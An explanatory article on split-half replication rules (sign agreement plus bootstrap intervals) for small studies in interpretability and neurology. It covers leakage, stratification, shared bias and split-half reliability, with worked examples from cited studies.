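# Split-half replication criteria in small studies of model internals and patient cohorts

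## What the two-half rule is and which problem it addresses

The two-half rule is a criterion for accepting a finding from a small sample. A researcher randomly divides the sample once into a discovery half and a validation half, and accepts an effect only if it has the same sign in both halves and a bootstrap confidence interval excludes zero in each. The rule and its close relatives are used in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and in the study of neurological patients. The difficulty in both fields is that researchers can measure many things, but often on only a few dozen prompts or people.

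Suppose a researcher has 40 stroke patients, a picture-naming score for each, and scans showing how much damage each patient has in each of 20 brain regions. Suppose also that damage in these regions is unrelated to naming. The researcher correlates damage in each region with the score and tests each correlation at the usual 5% significance level, so each test has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, and the largest correlation will typically be about 0.34 in size, large enough to seem worth reporting. If the researcher also has a second naming score, unrelated to the first, and can report whichever gives a significant result, the chance rises to 87%. In real data, damage is correlated across regions and naming scores are correlated with each other, so the tests are not independent and the true chances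 are somewhat lower.

The analysis here overfits, meaning that it picks up accidents of these 40 patients along with whatever holds for patients in general. Analytic flexibility, the freedom to choose regions, scores or exclusions after seeing what each choice yields, contributes to overfitting. The number of tests can also be larger than it looks. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) gives the example of an experiment with three factors of two, three and three levels, which has seven main effects and interactions to test and a 30% chance of at least one false positive. Small samples also make false positives look stronger. In the paper's simulations of two unrelated variables, the correlations that reached significance by chance were roughly 0.5 to 0.75 with 15 units and only 0.2 to 0.25 with 100.

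Much of this searching goes unrecorded. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes researchers who alternate for months between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests until they can no longer say which came first. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, requires an accurate count of those tests, which nobody has after months of this. Holding back part of the data removes the need for a count. However many regions the researcher tried on the first 20 patients, they test only the best one on the other 20, and if that region is irrelevant, its correlation there is as likely to be negative as positive.

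Model internals lend themselves to the same kind of search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging experiment in which a standard analysis found "emotional" activity in a dead fish. The paper tests BERT, a language model, with random weights and no training. Across 300 film-review sentences, some components of some layers correlated with whether the review was positive at p < 0.05. Correcting for multiple tests removes those correlations, and retesting them on a validation half would rule out most of them too. A simple classifier trained on the random network's activity also predicted sentiment better than chance under cross-validation, on sentences it had not seen. Splitting the data would not stop a researcher from wrongly crediting that result to something the network had learned, because the pattern is real.

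### The terms

A *unit* is what the researcher splits and resamples as one piece, such as a patient, a prompt or a picture. An *effect* is the quantity of interest, such as a correlation or an average difference between two conditions. Its estimate varies from sample to sample, and the *standard error* measures that variation. For an average, the standard error is the standard deviation of the units' values divided by the square root of the number of units, so halving a sample makes it about 1.4 times as large. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of cases over many repeated studies.

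The *bootstrap* gives such an interval without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution. With ten units, the researcher draws ten values at random from the ten, putting each back before the next draw, so that some units come up more than once and others not at all. Computing the effect on this new sample gives one bootstrap estimate. The researcher repeats this several thousand times, sorts the estimates, and removes the lowest and highest 2.5%. The range of the remaining estimates is the percentile bootstrap interval, which tends to be too narrow when there are as few as ten units.

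### The rule as a procedure

1. Decide what the unit is. Divide the units at random into two halves, record the random seed, and do not redraw.
2. Explore the discovery half freely, choosing the layer, region, feature or score.
3. Freeze the analysis: the choice itself, the exclusions, the formula for the effect and the predicted sign.
4. Estimate the effect in each half with the frozen analysis.
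5. Compare the two signs. If they differ, reject.
6. Compute a percentile bootstrap interval in each half by resampling that half's units. Accept the effect only if both intervals exclude zero.

Steps 5 and 6 together come down to one condition, that both intervals lie on the same side of zero.

Suppose a researcher tests a 12-layer model on 20 prompts, disabling one layer at a time and recording how many points the model's score falls on each prompt. In the discovery half, disabling layer 7 causes the largest average fall, so the researcher chooses layer 7 and then looks at the validation half. The table shows one discovery half and two possible validation halves.

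| Half | Fall in score on each of ten prompts | Mean | Bootstrap interval (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 9, 3, −1, 6, 1, 5, 9, 2, 7, −1 | 4.0 | 1.8 to 6.2 |
| Validation, case A | 2, 7, −2, 5, 1, 4, 8, −1, 5, 1 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 |
| Validation, case B | 4, −1, 7, 2, −4, 6, −1, 4, 1, −3 | 1.5 | −0.7 to 3.7 |

Case A passes because both means are positive and both intervals lie above zero. Case B fails because its validation interval extends below zero, even though its two means have the same sign. The ten validation prompts are compatible with no effect but also with an effect of 3, so the failure doesn't prove that layer 7 has no effect.

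Pooling all 20 prompts in case B would bring back the bias that the split was meant to remove. Ten of those prompts were used to choose layer 7 over eleven other layers, so their average of 4.0 is probably too high. Including them gives a pooled mean of 2.75 with a standard error of 0.87. The full-sample z (the estimate divided by its standard error) is then about 3.2, well above the usual threshold for significance.

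### Sequential and symmetric use

The procedure above is the *sequential use*, in which the researcher selects an effect in the discovery half and tests it in the validation half. Nearly all the evidence comes from the validation half. The discovery interval excludes zero more or less by construction, since the researcher looked for an effect whose interval did. In the stroke example, with 20 patients in each half and no true effects, the largest of the twenty discovery correlations is typically about 0.48, which exceeds the 0.44 needed for significance.

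Selection and testing can also use different trials from the same units. *Auditory cortex neurons that encode negative prediction errors respond to omissions* used odd-numbered trials to select neurons that respond when an expected sound is omitted, and even-numbered trials to test them. A stricter version also fixes the size of the test set before anyone opens the test data. In *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how models explain themselves, the power calculation gave a target of 154 usable items. After allowing for the 12.5% of items that had proved unusable in development, the protocol set the size at 200.

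In the *symmetric use*, the researcher chooses an analysis beforehand and runs it unchanged on both halves, so neither half is used to select anything for the other. *REDE* (2026), a study of gene activity in three cancers, splits the patients in each discovery cohort once with a recorded seed and fits the same statistical model to both halves. It keeps a gene only if it is significant in both with the same direction of change, using corrected significance tests instead of bootstrap intervals. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) uses a looser version that compares even- and odd-numbered rows of data and checks for matching signs, without an interval.

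The same result should be read differently in the two uses. If the researcher in case B had named layer 7 before collecting any data, selection would not have inflated its estimate in either half, and the full-sample z of 3.2 would have been sound evidence for an effect that the rule nonetheless rejects. Symmetric use can therefore reject a well-supported effect even when there is no selection to guard against, but it also checks that an effect does not depend on a few units that happened to land in the same half.

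Confusing a symmetric screen with a discovery and validation split does the most damage when a researcher tests all 20 regions in both halves, reports the ones that pass in both, and then describes the validation half as untouched, even though 20 tests were run on it too. An irrelevant region is still unlikely to pass twice, and a symmetric screen can be a respectable method, but readers need to know that it was a screen. The same applies when a researcher looks at the validation half, adjusts an exclusion criterion and tries again, because both halves have then been used for discovery.

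### Split-half reliability is something else

The phrase "split-half" has an older and more common meaning, from psychological testing. Split-half reliability is a correlation. The researcher scores every person twice, say once on the odd-numbered questions and once on the even-numbered ones, and correlates the two sets of scores across people. Each half-test is shorter than the full test and therefore noisier, so the raw correlation r understates the reliability of the whole. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

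reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r)

The Spearman-Brown formula raises a correlation of 0.60 between halves to 0.75, and one of 0.80 to 0.89. It assumes that the two halves measure the same thing equally well.

To calculate split-half reliability, the researcher divides the measurements and keeps every person in both halves, whereas the two-half rule divides the people. Reliability also measures something different. It is high when the differences between people persist from one half of the measurements to the other, regardless of the average effect. If four patients have treatment effects of −6, −2, 2 and 6 on the odd trials and the same effects on the even trials, the reliability is 1 and the average effect is zero. If a treatment instead helps every patient by the same 4 points and the rest is measurement noise, the effect may be clear while the reliability is close to zero.

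Interpretability researchers have adopted the measure. Mechanistic Validity's *F05 — Internal Consistency* describes a version for circuits, the parts of a network thought to carry out a task. Researchers score how faithfully each circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on each of two random halves of the prompts, correlate the two sets of scores, and apply the Spearman–Brown formula. A high value shows that the prompts form a coherent test but, according to the same page, not that the test measures the right thing.

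*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026) provides a large example of high reliability without a detectable effect. The study added random noise to the weights of LLaVA 1.6, a model that can name pictures, and compared its errors on 175 pictures with those of 88 people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. It repeated this with 50 seeds, each fixing one realisation of the noise. Reliability between odd and even seeds reached 0.9998. Yet the correlation between model and patients was only 0.112 for formal errors, where the speaker produces a similar-sounding word such as "mat" for "cat", with a bootstrap interval from −0.041 to 0.256. The model was almost perfectly consistent about which pictures it got wrong in this way, but these were not detectably the pictures that the patients got wrong. The interval leaves room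 for a weak relation that 175 pictures could not establish.

Huang (2026), in *Shared clones make random cell halves look reproducible in pooled screens*, examined a genetic screen of human T cells in which some interventions targeted genes that T cells do not use, and so should have had no effect. When Huang split the cells for each of these interventions at random, the two halves still pointed in the same direction in 96–100% of cases, largely because they contained descendants of the same few ancestor cells. Cells from separate rounds of gene transfer agreed 48–55% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Spearman–Brown accurately predicted the correlation after the number of cells was doubled (0.25 predicted, 0.24 observed), even though the agreement had nothing to do with the intervention.

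Software can add to the confusion. The *splithalfr* package (Pronk, 2025) computes split-half reliabilities with bootstrapped confidence intervals, so a methods section that mentions split halves and a bootstrap could be describing either procedure. Readers can tell which by checking whether the interval is for a reliability coefficient or an effect.

### Where data splitting comes from

Stone (1974), in *Cross-Validatory Choice and Assessment of Statistical Predictions*, traces the practice to Larson, who in 1931 randomly divided a sample of educational data to see how much a regression's accuracy fell on cases he had not used to fit it. Horst found a similar drop in 1941 when predicting success in marriage. Stone preferred the word "assessment" to "validation", which he said "has a ring of excessive confidence about it".

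In 1951 the psychologist Mosier proposed double cross-validation, which fits a regression in each half and applies each equation to the other half, so that every unit serves once for fitting and once for checking. Drasgow, Dorans and Tucker (1979), in *Estimators of the Squared Cross-Validity Coefficient*, used simulation to measure the drawback of fitting on only half the sample. In one condition with 12 predictors and 60 observations, double cross-validation estimated that the equation would explain 0.260 of the variance in new cases on average, whereas an equation fitted to all 60 actually explained 0.353. The estimate was accurate enough for a half-sample equation, but a researcher would normally use the full-sample one. Reinhardt, in *Estimating Result Replicability Using Double Cross-Validation and Bootstrap Methods*, later applied both double cross-validation and the bootstrap to a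 sample of 25 subjects. The two-half rule combines these methods, whereas Reinhardt used them as separate checks.

Machine learning made splitting data routine. *Dataset splitting*, a set of University of Cambridge teaching notes, distinguishes training data, development data for tuning, and test data for the final evaluation. Development data is also called "validation" data in that field, but the validation half of the two-half rule corresponds to the test set. The discovery half corresponds to the training and development data together. A later edition of the notes warns students that a standard significance test on the best of many runs is invalid, and adds that this problem does not arise if the test set is used only once.

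In 1975 the statistician David Cox published the classic analysis of splitting data for a significance test, the form of splitting closest to the two-half rule. *A note on data splitting with e-values* (Vovk, 2020) restates it. Cox considered several groups of measurements, of which at most one has a mean above zero. The analyst picks the group with the largest mean in the first portion of the data and tests only that group in the second. Cox compared this with an exact test that uses all the data and corrects for having picked the largest. With ten groups, a true effect of four full-sample standard errors and 40% of the data used for picking, splitting found the right group and declared it significant at the 1% level 64% of the time, against 82% for the exact test. Cox put the efficiency of splitting at about 80% overall, which he thought quite high for a method that leaves the analyst free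 to explore. He also raised the objection, repeated since, that two investigators who apply the method to the same data with different random splits can reach different conclusions.

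## What is split, and what both halves still share

A split separates only what differs from one unit to the next. If a researcher divides patients, the two halves contain different people who took the same test at the same clinic. A pass shows that the effect holds in both groups, but another test or clinic could still give a different result.

| Unit | What differs between the halves | What both halves share |
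|---|---|---|
| Patients | The people | The test, the scorer, the clinic |
| Sessions of the same patients | The day of testing | The people, the test, the clinic |
| Test items, such as pictures | The pictures | The people or the model that names them |
| Prompts from one template | The words filled in | The template's wording, the model |
| Perturbation seeds | The random noise | The model, the pictures, the patients |
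| Whole models | The model | The prompts, the scoring, often much of the training data |

Claims about patients in general need a split by patient. The 88 people with aphasia in the study by Yang and colleagues completed 1,007 naming sessions, typically 12 each. Splitting those sessions at random would put almost every patient in both halves, so the validation half would mostly confirm that the same people still make the same errors. A split by session is sensible for a claim about one person, such as whether a particular patient names tools worse than animals. A split by picture shows whether an effect depends on a few odd pictures, but both halves still share the same patients.

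The choice is easy to get wrong with prompts, because interpretability researchers often make them by filling names or objects into a few sentence templates. Suppose a study uses 40 prompts, eight from each of five templates. Disabling layer 7 has no average effect across all possible templates, but the effect for each template varies around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, and prompts from the same template vary around that template's effect with a standard deviation of another 2. A random split puts about four prompts from each template in each half. The two means then agree in sign about 80% of the time, because both halves contain the same five templates, which shift both means in the same direction. If the researcher treats prompts as the units, the effect passes the two-half rule about one time in seven, even without any selection. With 40 unrelated prompts, it would pass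 about one time in 800.

When both halves contain prompts from the same five templates, an effect specific to those templates can replicate. Adding more prompts from them makes this worse, because the intervals shrink while the template effects stay. A researcher who wants to generalize beyond the five needs more templates, with all the prompts from each template in the same half. Someone who only wants to describe those five templates can split by prompt, because the effect is real for them.

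To test a claim about language models in general, a study has to split whole models between the halves, but few studies test enough models to do this. Models, like prompts, can also be related. If several are fine-tuned versions of one base model, they belong in the same half.

### Related units on opposite sides

Leakage occurs when information from the validation half reaches the discovery half, so that the validation data are no longer new. Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, found an extreme example in DETECT, a study that records daily behaviour with sensors in people's homes. One part of the study had 87 personal records from 44 homes. In all 43 homes with two records, both residents had identical motion data, because the sensors covered the whole home, and identical weight readings. Only step counts and medication events looked like individual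 measurements. A random split of the 87 records would separate about half of these pairs, so any finding about motion would be tested partly on copies of the data that produced it.

The researchers kept one record per home so that the household was the unit. Their main conclusions held, but with wider uncertainty. The advantage of recent history over older history fell from 0.244 to 0.217 on their scale of predictive information.

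Neighbouring stretches of one person's record cause a milder version of the problem. Mahmood and colleagues compared two ways of setting a penalty that keeps a prediction model from overfitting. The first left out one time window at a time, but the model was still trained on the windows on either side, which were near-duplicates of the missing one. This gave penalties of about 0.7 to 1.6. Tuning on a separate slice of the data gave penalties of 62 to 127, which led to better predictions on new data in all eight comparisons.

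Keeping related observations in the same half prevents this kind of leakage. Zhao, Small and Rosenbaum (2017), in *Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses*, advise researchers with clustered data to divide the clusters at random and keep each one whole. A twin study can randomly assign whole families to each half, and the bootstrap should then resample families too. Random grouping does not help with a single long recording, and Zhao and colleagues exclude single time series from their method. Mahmood and colleagues instead divided each record by date, leaving a gap between the earlier and later parts.

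Stratifying, by contrast, keeps chance from making the halves unequal in an important characteristic. If 20 of 40 stroke patients have severe aphasia, a random division into equal halves puts at least 13 of them on one side about 11% of the time. An effect that exists only in severe aphasia might then pass in one half and fail in the other. Dividing the severe and milder patients separately puts ten of each in both halves. Researchers can combine the two methods by assigning whole families within each level of severity. Stratification works only for recorded characteristics, and it adds no information about other kinds of patient.

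### Three ways to draw the split

A random number generator with a recorded seed can split any list of units, and other researchers can rerun the split. They get the same halves only if the list is in the same order and the software still produces the same numbers, so it is safer to save the assignments as well. The seed has to be fixed before the analysis, because a researcher could otherwise easily try new seeds until the result looks good.

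The order of the data determines an odd/even split, so it cannot be redrawn. The split also spreads gradual changes, such as a patient tiring during a session, over both halves. It fails when the order itself has a pattern. If a file alternates true and false statements, each half contains only one kind, and if it lists twins one after the other, each half gets one twin from every pair. The split is harmless for perturbation seeds, because seed 7 has no more in common with seed 9 than with seed 8.

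The third option is a hash function, which turns an identifier such as a patient number into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. Units with an even result can go in one half and units with an odd result in the other. Each unit then stays in its half even if someone sorts the file or adds records, although the halves are only roughly equal in size. The choice of identifier determines which units are split. Hashing DETECT's personal record numbers could put residents of the same home in different halves, whereas hashing its household numbers would keep them together.

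### Preparing the data before the split

Even with independent units, information leaks between the halves if the researcher prepares the data on the full sample before splitting it. Dividing every value by the full-sample standard deviation hardly matters, because it rescales both halves equally and leaves their signs unchanged. Subtracting the full-sample mean is riskier. In case A of the earlier example, the mean falls in score were 4.0 and 3.0. Centring all 20 values on their common mean of 3.5 would turn these into +0.5 and −0.5, so halves that clearly agreed would appear to disagree. Mahmood and colleagues avoid such problems by calculating their scaling constants on the training period and applying them unchanged to later data.

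Selecting features on the full sample can produce far more false passes than selecting them on the discovery half. Suppose a researcher has 10,000 features of a model's activity, none of them related to the outcome. The strongest feature in the discovery half has a 2.5% chance of also passing in the validation half. If the researcher instead picks the strongest feature on the full sample and then splits the data, it passes in both halves about 77% of the time, assuming independent features and accurate intervals. Both halves helped to choose the feature, so its estimate is too high in both. The difference is much smaller with fewer candidates. With 20 features, the chance of a false pass is 2.4% after selection on the full sample and 1.6% after selection on the discovery half.

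Leakage is harder to notice when a network learns the features. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns features from a model's activity without using the outcome, but if it trains on every prompt, its features still adapt to the validation prompts. Researchers can avoid this by training it on the discovery half alone or on text that includes neither half. When Mahmood and colleagues checked for leakage, they found no case in which the prediction model's input included the behaviour to be predicted. That behaviour did sometimes overlap with the data used to train the encoder, the network that summarises a person's history, and they reported a corrected experiment.

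### Fifty seeds of one model

Adding perturbation seeds takes only computing time, so researchers can use many of them and get halves that agree almost perfectly. The aphasia study used 50 seeds and had a split-half reliability of 0.9998. For correct answers, the correlation between the model and the patients was 0.498. Across individual seeds, it ranged from 0.488 to 0.508, with a standard deviation of 0.0042.

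This agreement comes from averaging. Each seed covers 40 layers, ten noise strengths and ten settings for the share of the layer that receives noise, so one picture's score for one seed is already an average over 4,000 attempts, and the random effects of the noise largely cancel out. Working the Spearman–Brown formula backwards from 50 seeds to one gives a correlation of about 0.99 between the picture scores of any two seeds, so the 50 seeds nearly repeat the same measurement.

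With seeds as the units, a 95% interval for the average correlation would run from about 0.495 to 0.497. The study's own bootstrap interval, which resamples pictures, is about a hundred times as wide, from 0.374 to 0.605. The result would therefore barely change with new noise but might change considerably with new pictures. Neither interval accounts for using different patients or a different model.

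All 50 seeds belong to one model, so agreement between them cannot show that the match with patients is a property of the architecture. Yang and colleagues nevertheless treat each seed as an independent replication and take the agreement as confirmation of this. The same problem affects the counts of significant seeds. All 50 seeds gave a significant correlation for each of the six response types that matched the patients, and none did for formal errors. The researchers read the result for formal errors as a genuine absence of signal, but repeating the same 175 pictures with new noise can hardly make a weak correlation significant. Peculiarities of the model also recur across seeds. LLaVA almost never names the picture of slippers correctly, because the image is ambiguous, and this counts against it in odd and even seeds alike. PRISM, a related method for finding the layers in which naming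 errors arise, also treats each seed as a subject.

Other analyses in the study give better evidence on these points. The researchers predicted how hard patients would find pictures left out of the fit, and these predictions correlated with the results at 0.303 (p = 0.04). The match between model and patients was also similar in the most severe, middle and mildest thirds of the patients, at 0.421, 0.500 and 0.432. Four smaller models gave correlations of only 0.21 to 0.27, though all were significant. The researchers ran these models with a different implementation, so it is unclear how much of the drop is due to the models.

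### Bias common to both halves

The estimate in each half has three parts:

discovery estimate = true effect + bias + noise in the discovery half

validation estimate = true effect + bias + noise in the validation half

A random split gives the two halves different noise but the same bias. Subtracting one half's estimate from the other removes the bias along with the true effect, so comparing the halves cannot reveal the bias.

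For example, one speech therapist might score all the patients, know which of them have damage in a certain region, and mark those patients 3 points too low. If the damage has no real effect and the standard error in each half is 1 point, the false effect passes the two-half rule 72% of the time. With four times as many patients, it passes almost every time. An automatic scorer can cause the same problem. In the aphasia study, a single classifier sorted the model's answers into error types. Its F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across types, and any systematic mistakes it makes will recur with every seed. The patients also all came through one research centre in South Carolina.

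Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, ran into several shared problems in a much larger dataset. They used a hash of each submission's identifier to split borderline submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, from 2019 to 2025 into a discovery half and a "confirmatory" half. Papers without an author from a top-25 institution had a lower acceptance rate than other papers with the same reviewer scores, by 0.5 percentage points in the discovery half and 1.6 in the confirmatory half. Both gaps were significant after correction for multiple tests, so the finding passes a version of the two-half rule that uses significance tests instead of bootstrap intervals.

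One possible explanation is a confound, a third factor that produces the association. Whoever makes the final decision reads the paper and may notice strengths that the scores miss. If papers from prestigious institutions have more of these strengths, the gap will appear in both halves even without favouritism.

The standard errors were also doubtful in both halves, because the data covered only seven conference years, too few for the usual correction for similarities between papers from the same year. The researchers therefore added a permutation test, which shuffled the prestige labels within each year 9,999 times to see how often chance alone produced a gap as large as the one observed. The p-values were 0.67 in the discovery half and 0.20 in the confirmatory half, so neither gap was significant.

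The results for gender are another reason to doubt the standard errors. Author teams that included a woman, as inferred from names, had a significant advantage of 2.6 points in one half and a significant disadvantage of 0.6 points in the other. Zhao and colleagues point out that both halves of a randomly split sample come from the same population, so a hypothesis about that population is either true or false, whichever half is used to test it. At least one of the two gender results must therefore be wrong.

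Ibrahim and colleagues use the word "confirmatory" cautiously. They call the split "an internal replication device rather than a genuinely held-out sample" because they had access to all the papers while writing the data-preparation code, and because the same author can have papers in both halves. They registered a plan for most of the later tests before running them, but acknowledge that this does not make the shared dataset a held-out one.

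For a cleaner test, they used the 2026 submissions, which they had not collected or examined before registering the plan. Among 5,486 borderline papers, the gap was 2.8 points, and this time it passed the permutation test (p = 0.033). This is better evidence than the agreement between the two halves, but it comes from the same conference, with the same possible confound and the same definition of prestige. The definition matters because in the earlier years the gap nearly disappears if the cut-off is the top 10 institutions instead of the top 25.

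### Splitting along a real difference

To test whether a shared bias explains a result, researchers need groups in which the bias is likely to differ. Mahmood and colleagues applied the sign-and-interval rule to two separate cohorts in DETECT, one of 57 people living alone and one of 44 households with several residents. In one experiment, they shuffled the order of the four most recent five-day windows before predicting the next one. This reduced predictive information by 0.041 for people living alone (interval 0.025 to 0.058) and by 0.023 for households (0.014 to 0.031), so the effect passed.

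A peculiarity of people who live alone could not easily explain both results, but a sensor problem could. The researchers had coded missing readings as zeros, so a model that seemed to predict behaviour might have been predicting which devices were working. To check whether this affected their comparison of recent and older history, they repeated it using only motion data, which had no such zeros. The advantage of recent history shrank but remained in both cohorts. They describe the agreement between the cohorts as consistency within a study and do not claim independent replication.

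In DETECT, a model that learned to treat more distant days of a person's life as equivalent retained less information about current behaviour. The same result appeared in an external replication with 199 participants from GLOBEM, a separate study that collected data from mobile phones.

A researcher with only one dataset can also look for groups within it. Cross-screening, a method from Zhao and colleagues, normally starts with a random split. The researcher uses each half to plan the analysis of the other, and a finding needs to pass in only one half, at a stricter significance level. A finding that passes in both has been replicated, but Zhao and colleagues write that the technical value of this is "not obvious" when the halves are random.

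They deal with hidden bias by calculating how strong it would have to be to explain a result. In 234 matched pairs, each with one person who ate a lot of fish and one who ate little or none, the same two measures of mercury in the blood were selected from 46 biomarkers in both halves. For one of these measures, the difference remained significant in both halves even if an unmeasured factor could multiply a person's odds of being the fish eater in the pair by nine. If it could multiply the odds by 11, the difference remained significant in only one half.

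Roy, Bogomolov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration, Confirmation, and Replication in the Same Observational Study*, split their sample deliberately rather than at random. To study how carrying an unwanted pregnancy to term affects women later in life, they divided participants in a long-running Wisconsin study into Catholics and non-Catholics. Some of the Catholic women may have become pregnant because they followed their church's teaching against contraception. For the non-Catholics, a more likely reason was choosing not to use contraception or using it incorrectly. If unwanted pregnancy was associated with depression in both groups, it would take two separate biases to produce that result without a real effect. Observant Catholics would have to be more prone to depression than less observant ones, and non-Catholics who used contraception incorrectly would have to be more prone to it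 than those who used it properly.

*Protocol for an Observational Study on the Effects of Giving Births* (2022) set out the design in advance. The researchers first agreed on the split and a list of outcomes, and then formed two teams. Each team explored the outcomes in one group freely and wrote a plan for testing the other group, with a 2.5% limit on the chance of any false positive. A finding counted as replicable only if both plans confirmed it. The protocol explains that free exploration is legitimate because, as long as the teams work separately, each plan depends only on data that are independent of the data it will be tested on.

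No finding replicated. The team that had explored the Catholic data correctly predicted four differences among the non-Catholics, including more depression and more divorces or separations in women who had had an unwanted pregnancy. The other team chose to test a narrower measure first, a lack of positive feelings. That test failed among the Catholics, and under the plan's rules the testing stopped before overall depression was tested. The first team had seen more depression after unwanted pregnancies in the Catholic data (p = 0.017), so the two groups did not contradict each other. However, the evidence among Catholics was weak, and an automated version of cross-screening that tested depression in both groups did not replicate the depression finding either. Roy and colleagues suggest that more discussion between the teams beforehand would improve the chances of replication.

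Deliberate splits have a drawback when the groups differ. *Chiseling* (2025), a paper on finding subgroups in which a treatment works, discusses starting with a two-team split, for example with people under 45 in one part and everyone else in the other. This works best when the dividing variable does not change the other relationships in the data, so that findings from one part carry over to the other. If a treatment helps only people under 45, a rule that requires success in both parts will reject it.

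## What sign agreement shows

Two halves show sign agreement when the estimated effect is positive in both or negative in both. If d₁ is the estimate in the discovery half and d₂ the estimate in the validation half, the condition is d₁ × d₂ > 0. It does not depend on the size or uncertainty of the estimates, so average falls of 4.0 and 0.01 points meet it, as do falls of 4.0 and 3.0 points.

If the true effect is zero and the halves are independent, each estimate is as likely to be positive as negative. Two of the four possible combinations of signs agree, so the halves agree in sign 50% of the time. Searching the discovery half does not change this, because the estimate in the validation half is still equally likely to have either sign. If the researcher predicts the sign before looking at either half and counts only agreement in that direction, the chance level drops to 25%.

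For a real effect, let p be the probability that one half gives the correct sign. Both halves are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², so:

probability of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If the estimates are normally distributed, p depends only on the half-sample z, which here means the true effect divided by the standard error in one half.

| Half-sample z | One half has the correct sign (p) | The halves agree | Share of agreements in the wrong direction |
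|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | (no correct direction) |
| 0.5 | 69% | 57% | 17% |
| 1 | 84% | 73% | 3% |
| 2 | 98% | 96% | 0.05% |

The two halves of a study agree in sign 50% of the time when there is no effect, and only slightly more often when the effect is weak. Even an effect so strong that the halves always agree produces agreement only twice as often as no effect, so agreement can at most double the odds that an effect is real. If features with no effect and features with a z of 1 in each half are equally common, real effects make up 59% of the features that agree, compared with 50% before the check. Disagreement can be much more informative. An effect with a z of 2 in each half produces opposite signs only 4% of the time, about an eleventh of the rate for no effect.

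Sign agreement is more convincing across more samples. When there is no effect, the chance that k independent samples all have the same sign is 2 × 0.5ᵏ. Sign agreement between two halves of one sample therefore can never give a p-value below 0.5, and it takes six samples to get below 0.05. *Genome-Wide Association and Functional Follow-Up Reveals New Loci for Kidney Function* used this reasoning to look for DNA variants whose effects had the same direction in many separate cohorts. No variant reached the study's threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, but the researchers followed up one new variant with a p-value of 4.0 × 10⁻⁷.

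### A check that uses only signs

*Anatomy of Post-Training* relies on sign agreement without an interval. The researchers kept 259,842 examples from Dolci, a dataset for training language models. Each example has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Training on these examples makes a model write more like the chosen responses, and the researchers wanted to predict which habits it would pick up.

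They used a sparse autoencoder to find features of the model's activity and grouped these into 814 clusters, each roughly corresponding to a concept, such as religious discussion. They also grouped the examples into 512 clusters by topic. Each example's score for a concept, from −1 to 1, is the average of the values of the features in that concept's cluster. A feature counts as +1 if it is active on more than 1% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the chosen response but not in the rejected one, −1 in the opposite case, and 0 otherwise.

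The check then runs as follows for each pairing of a topic with a concept:

1. Put examples with even row numbers in one half and those with odd row numbers in the other.
2. In each half, take the average score inside the topic and subtract the average score of the other examples in that half. Leave out the 12,993 examples with almost no feature activity.
3. Set an indicator to 1 if both differences are larger than 10⁻⁶ in absolute size and have the same sign. Otherwise set it to 0 and drop the pairing.
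4. Rank the remaining pairings by the smaller of the two absolute differences.

The subtraction in step 2 prevents a trivial kind of agreement. If chosen responses are generally longer, many features will be more active in them on every topic, and a comparison with zero would give a positive sign in both halves. Grouping by topic doesn't favour either sign, because it ignores which response was chosen.

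The threshold of 10⁻⁶ excludes little besides exact zeros. With ten features in a concept and 200 examples from the topic in each half, a change in one feature on one example moves the average by 0.0005. A pairing with no real difference therefore passes about half the time. There are 416,768 pairings, so about 208,000 would pass even if none had a real difference. The researchers also hide concepts with fewer than ten features, which lowers the number that pass but not the proportion. They do not report how many pairings passed, so readers cannot compare the pass rate with 50%.

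Ranking pairings by the smaller of their two differences filters out more noise than sign agreement alone. Suppose one pairing has differences of 0.30 and 0.02 in the two halves, and another has 0.12 and 0.10. The first has the larger average, but the second ranks higher because its smaller difference is 0.10 rather than 0.02. When there is no real effect, both differences exceed one standard error in the same direction 5% of the time, and two standard errors 0.1% of the time.

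However, the ranking uses raw differences, and some are much noisier than others. The topics contain between 28 and 2,025 examples, so if scores vary equally within them, the smallest topic's average is about 8.5 times as noisy as the largest's. Small topics can therefore still rank high because of noise, and the minimum size of 25 examples excludes none of them. The researchers chose raw differences because a trivial difference can be highly significant in a very large topic. Their software also lets users rank by z.

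The researchers introduced the split because their significance statistic treats examples as independent, although some share topics, templates or sources. Splitting by row number does not solve this, because examples from one template will usually land in both halves. Training a model on Dolci provided a better test. The predicted changes in the model's use of each concept closely matched the actual ones (R² = 0.9). This supports the method as a whole but does not show how much the sign check contributed.

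### Counting agreements over many features

A study with many features can check whether the proportion that agree in sign exceeds the 50% expected by chance. Ndubuisi (2026), in *What Carries the Signal in Pathology Foundation-Model Atlases?*, built an "atlas" that grouped 285 people with breast cancer by how their tumours looked in microscope images, then looked for genes whose activity differed between groups. The study split the patients into 199 for discovery and 86 for testing, and repeated this with three random seeds. Among the 50 most significant genes in the discovery patients, 75.3 ± 13.9% had an effect in the same direction in the test patients.

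About 38 of the 50 genes agree in sign, compared with 25 expected by chance. This could happen in at least two ways. About half of the genes might have no effect and agree half the time, while the others have strong effects and always agree. Or all 50 might have weak effects, each with a 75% chance of showing the right sign in 86 patients. The proportion alone does not distinguish these cases or identify which genes have real effects.

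A binomial test treats the 50 genes as separate coin tosses and gives a probability of 0.00015 for 38 or more agreements. But genes often rise and fall together. In the extreme case, the 50 genes might form five groups of ten that always move together, which is equivalent to five coin tosses. At least 40 genes would then agree by chance 19% of the time, but the binomial test would give a probability of 0.00001. Correlation leaves the average agreement at 50% but makes results far from 50% much more common.

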